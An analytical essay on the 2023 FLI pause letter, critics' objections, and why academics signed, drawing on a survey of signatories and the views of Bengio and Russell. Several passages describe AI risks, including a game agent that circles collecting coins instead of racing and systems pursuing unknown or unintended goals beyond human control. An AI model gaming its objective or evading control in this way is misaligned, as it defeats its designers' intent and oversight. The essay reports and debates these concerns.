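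*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), by Torben Swoboda and co-authors, reconstructs and assesses the distraction argument and two others. One co-author, Risto Uuk, works for FLI, so the paper is not a neutral source in this dispute. Philosophical analysis like this can clarify that critics would have to show both that attention to extinction takes attention away from present harms and that the attention lost was worth more than the attention gained. But it cannot show how foundations, lawmakers or editors have behaved.

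Press coverage of the pause letter offers limited, mixed evidence about its effect on newsrooms. FLI's warning got the headlines, but it also gave the critics a chance to be heard. Popular Science, for example, used its article on the letter to mention the very low wages of Kenyan contractors who had reviewed disturbing material to improve ChatGPT. A handful of articles can't show whether reporters would have written more about such workers if FLI had published nothing.

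The record on government is mixed too. Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 concentrated on the most advanced models. More than 100 unions, campaign groups and experts protested in an open letter that it had marginalised the communities and workers whom AI affects most. The summit lasted only two days, and the more speculative risks took up most of that time. But in the same week President Biden signed an executive order, since revoked, that dealt with both dangerous capabilities and discrimination. The EU and California have also introduced much of the transparency that the four authors wanted. Fear of extinction did not stop lawmakers from acting on present harms, though it may have slowed them.

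Gebru's own complaint was largely about money. She told Truthdig that effective altruists had moved from the fringe of AI to leading its funding, that Anthropic had received hundreds of millions of dollars from them, and that they were preventing her from doing her job. They do influence the field, but Anthropic's investors would not necessarily have funded research on bias or labour conditions instead. To show that such research lost money to work on existential risk, someone would need to trace what particular funders cut when they began supporting that work.

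A weaker version of the charge is easier to defend, namely that the outlook of funders and organisers affects which risks get attention. The Musk Foundation gave FLI about $4.2 million in 2021 and was its largest listed donor that year, according to PC Gamer. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave it far more in the same year, about $665 million in cryptocurrency, as Politico reported in 2024. Neither gift shows that a donor chose what FLI wrote, but the gifts do show how a group with a particular view of the future could afford to publicise it widely, which few organisations of gig workers or data labellers could do.

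Existential risk researchers have recognised a similar problem in their own field. The *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies* (2023), written after a workshop that May, said the field did not yet have the diversity of methods and perspectives it needed. AlgorithmWatch argues that a narrow focus on human survival can look neutral, because hardly anybody favours extinction, while it draws attention away from harms that are more immediate but harder to count. If FLI had consulted data labellers and artists about the pause letter, as well as AI experts and the heads of non-profits, it would probably have asked for protections for labellers and artists too.

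## Why did academics sign, and how did their reasons differ from the authors' objections?

Many academics who signed FLI's letter did not believe all of it. They thought AI companies were moving too fast and hoped a letter with famous names on it would make companies, governments or the public pay attention. Some signed even though they worried about the same harms as the Stochastic Parrots authors.

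### The signatory survey

The best evidence about why academics signed comes from two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked the earliest signatories for their reasons. They emailed the first hundred signatories with public email addresses and nearly every early signatory connected with MIT, 143 people in all. They received 37 contributions, 21 through conversations and the rest through written answers.

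This was a course paper without peer review, and it covers only people who were willing to answer, about a quarter of those on the list. FLI had personally approached the early signatories, so they may have little in common with the tens of thousands who signed later. Most of the interviews took place in late April and early May 2023, after a month of public criticism, so interviewees had some reason to play down any belief in the letter's more dramatic parts. However, every interviewee read and approved the account of their views. Struckman and Kupiec usually write "many" or "several" instead of giving numbers, so their paper is good evidence that some signatories had these reasons but weaker evidence of how common each reason was.

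Even so, their main finding is lopsided enough to take seriously. Almost none of the signatories had much hope of a six-month pause, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic scenario that parts of the letter described. Some did want a pause. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist at the University of British Columbia, thought it would be wise to give everybody time to breathe. James Koppel, who trains software engineers, went further than FLI. He thought nobody could safely build anything more powerful than GPT-4, and that even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity was reason enough not to try. But very few signed because they expected the laboratories to stop. Pierre Baldi, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, who was not named in the survey as a contributor, told Murray, a writer at the university, that he had signed on the first day despite doubting that a real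 pause was possible.

Their hopes for the letter varied. Reiner thought it gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. Alessandro Perilli, a former software executive, doubted that researchers or ethicists could hold back anyone with a chance of building the first artificial general intelligence, and put more faith in press coverage and regulators. Joe Kwon, who studies how models behave in unfamiliar situations, said he would be happy if the letter drew attention to AI's risks, even if the moratorium failed.

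### Four academics with different worries

Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter, but he signed because he saw it as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said that AI was too important to leave to the free market. He worried about phishing emails, political and economic polarisation, and the automation of office jobs. "Doomsday is not upon us," he told the students. Although he doubted FLI's reasoning, he was one of three contributors who raised the idea of regulating advanced AI as tightly as nuclear and biological weapons.

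Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought FLI was asking for the wrong thing for the wrong reasons, but he signed because the main signatories were well known enough to make an impact. One of his concerns was chatbots' influence on their users, including the risk of suicide that FLI had also raised.

Alan Winfield, a robot ethicist at the University of the West of England, came closest to sharing the Stochastic Parrots authors' objections. He was angry that technology companies outsource content moderation to poorer countries, where workers spend hours a day looking at disturbing material for low pay and with no psychological support. Kenyan moderators had sued Meta days before FLI's letter appeared. Winfield also objected that huge companies were making fortunes from research the public had paid for, and he thought it absurd to pursue ever more complex AI during a climate emergency.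 FLI's letter covers none of these complaints, but he signed it because he wanted regulators to act.

It is hard to tell how many signatories shared Winfield's concern for workers. Struckman and Kupiec write that several did, but Winfield is the only named signatory whose views on working conditions they describe. The most pointed remarks they report about data labellers' pay come from Yu-Ting Kuo, a former Microsoft executive who spoke to them but had not signed the letter.

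Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding it for good results), compared AI companies with civil engineers. An engineer who invents a new kind of bridge does not simply build it and "let the public try it". Barto was also uneasy about the technology itself. A system pursues the goal its designers specify, which may not be the one they wanted, and they may not know beforehand what it will do to reach it. Struckman and Kupiec give the example of a program that is supposed to maximise its score in a racing game and ends up driving in circles to collect coins. Signatories feared what a far more powerful system might do with a badly chosen goal.

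### Bengio and Russell

Yoshua Bengio, whom FLI had consulted while writing the letter, supported it more strongly than Vardi or Baeza-Yates, but his reasons were not mainly about extinction either. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, he wrote that he would probably not have signed such a letter a year earlier, and that unexpectedly fast progress had changed his mind. Machines could now converse well enough to pass as people, and somebody could use them to spread disinformation and manipulate voters. More powerful tools might also concentrate power in a few people, companies or countries, which he thought would endanger democracy, competitive markets and global security.

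He did not think GPT-4 would become autonomous and threaten humanity, and said that the letter did not claim this. He thought people were more likely to misuse such systems, or use them without understanding the consequences. He distanced himself from much longtermist writing. He argued that long-term risks matter, but that we have to weigh them by their probability, and that they become more uncertain the further ahead we look. He said that harm to people alive today, such as discrimination, is much more tangible and "should not be put aside". He asked for more research from the social sciences and humanities as well as more technical work.

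The Stochastic Parrots authors could have written much of this, since they had also warned against programs that imitate people. But they attributed the illusion to readers, while Bengio thought the programs themselves had become much more capable. Both can be true, because readers can be fooled whether or not a program is capable.

Stuart Russell gave a different reason in a Guardian article of 2 April 2023. He argued that companies had released systems with abilities beyond human capacity, and that governments must step in if the companies refuse to see the risks, according to CHAI's *AI has much to offer humanity. It could also wreak terrible harm* (2023), a summary from his research centre at Berkeley. Russell had asked Sébastien Bubeck, who led an early Microsoft study of GPT-4, whether the model had developed its own goals and was acting on them, and Bubeck replied, "We have no idea."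 Russell accepted that GPT-4 had a limited ability to make and carry out complex plans, but saw no guarantee that later versions would share this weakness.

Russell argues that nobody can be confident of controlling a system that plans well if nobody can say what it is trying to do. The weak point in 2023 was the claim about abilities beyond human capacity, which fitted GPT-4's breadth of knowledge but not its performance at whole jobs. But the argument does not depend on that claim, because it applies to the next systems as much as to the current one. In the World Economic Forum's *What The Letter Demanding To 'Pause AI Experiments' Is Really About*, Russell complained that some people had misread the letter as calling for a ban on AI research.

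### How their reasons compare with the DAIR statement

| Concern | DAIR statement | Surveyed signatories | Bengio and Russell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | Companies exploit workers | Mostly job losses; Winfield and some others also worried about working conditions | Not among Bengio's stated reasons |
| Misinformation | Synthetic media damage the information ecosystem | A common worry, including fraud and propaganda | Bengio's main short-term concern |
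| Concentrated power | One of three main harms | A common worry | A danger to democracy and markets, for Bengio |
| Environment | Not mentioned, though the 2021 paper began with it | Very few raised it; Winfield did | Bengio wanted AI to help with climate change |
| Opaque models | Companies should disclose data and architecture | Nobody understands how the models reach their answers | Bengio wanted more transparency; Russell feared unknown goals |
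| Loss of control | A distraction based on imaginary "digital minds" | A few gave it priority, such as Koppel | Russell's main reason; a longer-term risk for Bengio |
| Who should decide | The people most affected | Not the market alone; most looked to regulators | Governments, after wide public debate for Bengio |

The two sides agreed most about misinformation and concentrated power. Some signatories also shared the authors' dislike of treating machines as people, even though FLI had written of "digital minds". Camilo Rojas, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, thought it unnecessary and dangerous to make AI seem human. He cited products that present ChatGPT as a personal coach, since people form strong bonds with coaches. Perilli made a similar point about ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot that some users became attached to. He said that machines had become more powerful since then, while people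 had not changed.

Both groups objected to opaque models, but they wanted to know different things. The DAIR authors wanted to know what a company had put into its model, which a law can force the company to reveal. Russell and many of the surveyed signatories wanted to know why a model gives a particular answer. In 2023 the companies often did not know this either, so releasing every document the DAIR authors asked for might not have answered Russell's question.

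### Is the danger in the systems or in the companies?

Gebru and her coauthors agreed that it was "indeed time to act", as Fox Business reported, but they blamed the companies. Several signatories were more forgiving. Phillip Isola of MIT, who had spent a year at OpenAI, blamed competition. Benjamin Kuipers of the University of Michigan said the companies did not want to destroy the world, but did not trust one another enough to slow down.

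Barto's bridge analogy suggests that blaming systems and blaming companies are partly compatible. A badly designed bridge is dangerous in itself, and whoever opened it to traffic is also at fault. Winfield likewise called the release of poorly understood models "bad engineering", which criticizes both the product and its maker. On The New Yorker Radio Hour in 2023, Bengio said that a company pursuing profit within the law is a little like an AI pursuing the wrong goal, because both may do what they were set up to do at society's expense. Society tries to correct companies' behavior through laws and regulations.

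Russell and the authors still disagree about what good conduct could achieve. If the danger comes entirely from careless or greedy companies, disclosure and liability should remove most of it. Russell worries that even a careful company could build a system that does something nobody intended. The authors could reply that a company which releases a system it cannot control is not being careful. That is a fair answer about who should pay for the damage, but even a well-meaning company would still need to know how to make the system controllable. Learning how requires technical safety research, which the authors left out of their demands.

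### Was it right to sign?

The authors were dismayed by the number of computing professionals who signed, because they thought hype "deceives people into thinking that there is a sentient being" behind the output (quoted in Axbom, 2023). If they were right, a computer scientist's signature is particularly damaging, because the public relies on computer scientists to say what the machines can do.

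Benjamin Rosman of the University of the Witwatersrand gave the most common defence. He told the students that nobody agrees with everything in a document like this, so you weigh it up and sign if you agree on the whole. Bengio wrote that signing an open letter on one subject does not commit anyone to the other signatories' opinions. This is true, but it addresses a complaint about the other signatories, whereas the authors objected to the letter itself.

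When he announced that he had signed the letter, Gary Marcus, a psychologist and AI critic at New York University, raised the same doubt as Mitchell about the GPT-4 threshold. Soon afterwards, in *The Open Letter Controversy*, he acknowledged legitimate concerns about hype in the letter, but said they did not weaken the case for reining in systems that companies were rolling out so widely.

Rosman's defence works for people like himself and Marcus, but not for Vardi, who disagreed with nearly all of the letter, or Baeza-Yates, who rejected both its request and its reasons. Their names suggested that two distinguished computer scientists agreed with FLI, and readers of the list could not tell that they did not. Both men could answer that the publicity justified signing. Struckman and Kupiec credit the experts' signatures with making the letter famous, and a more careful statement might have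 attracted little notice. The Stochastic Parrots authors got press coverage without signing, but largely because they were replying to a letter that was already in the news.

Publicity is a reasonable motive for signing a letter with some faults, but somebody who signs a letter they think is mostly wrong helps spread its errors. Marcus and Bengio handled this better by publishing their own reasons, so readers could tell what they were endorsing.

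### What the signatories did later

Six months after the letter, eight prominent signatories commented in the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). None expressed regret, although the institute would have had little reason to print it if they had. Russell joked that humanity had spent years sending out-of-office replies to an email from aliens announcing their arrival, and that the letter had finally got humanity to read it. Danielle Allen, a political scientist at Harvard, was relieved that governments had begun to act. Marcus was as worried as before, and his complaint matched a demand in the DAIR statement. He said that no major company had committed to being open about its training data or had revealed enough about its models' architecture.

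FLI credited the letter with starting a global conversation, and pointed to hearings in Congress, emergency meetings at the White House and a stricter draft of the EU's AI law. Some of this would probably have happened anyway, because ChatGPT had already made AI a political subject. FLI had also changed its proposals a little. It now wanted audits to cover "risks and biases", whereas its letter had left out bias.

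Bengio's views changed the most. Later in 2023, he wrote in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that his concern had grown gradually through the winter and spring. He had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now thought it would take between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. AI's progress since then has made the early part of that range look much more plausible. Bengio had also noticed that people could cheaply adapt a harmless chatbot for malicious purposes, or turn it into an agent that pursued goals on the internet. After reading more about AI safety, he concluded that nobody yet knew how to make such an agent controllable.

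This moved him further from the Stochastic Parrots authors than when he signed. In his first post, he described loss of control as a longer-term risk that deserved study alongside disinformation. In the second, he compared the possible misuse of AI to nuclear war and pandemics and took the risk of extinction seriously. But he had not become a longtermist in the authors' sense. He wrote about his 20-month-old grandchild and the many people whose lives AI might damage or destroy, not about trillions of people in the distant future.

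In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit working on guardrails for AI agents. That October he also signed the Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s Statement on Superintelligence, which Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) covered on the day of its release. BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call* reported that FLI defined superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The signatories want its development prohibited until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. By late 2026 FLI counted 134,015 signatures, more than four times as many as for the pause letter.

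In comments that the Future of Life Institute published with the statement, Russell denied that it was a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense. That description is generous, since the statement calls for a "prohibition", though governments could lift it. FLI had dropped the six-month limit and the comparison with GPT-4, and instead named the kind of system it wanted to stop. This target is easier to understand, but a regulator would still have to judge in advance which training run might produce a superintelligence.

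Like Mitchell's call against fully autonomous agents, the statement sets no end date. The authors' complaint about present harms also applies to it, since a ban on superintelligence would not help today's data labellers or artists.

FLI moved closer to the authors on who should decide, since the 2025 signatories wanted development to wait for public as well as scientific support. Bengio wrote beside his signature that the public needed "a much stronger say" in such decisions. The statement does not specify whether an opinion poll, a parliamentary vote or a referendum would count as public buy-in, or whether people in every country would have to agree.
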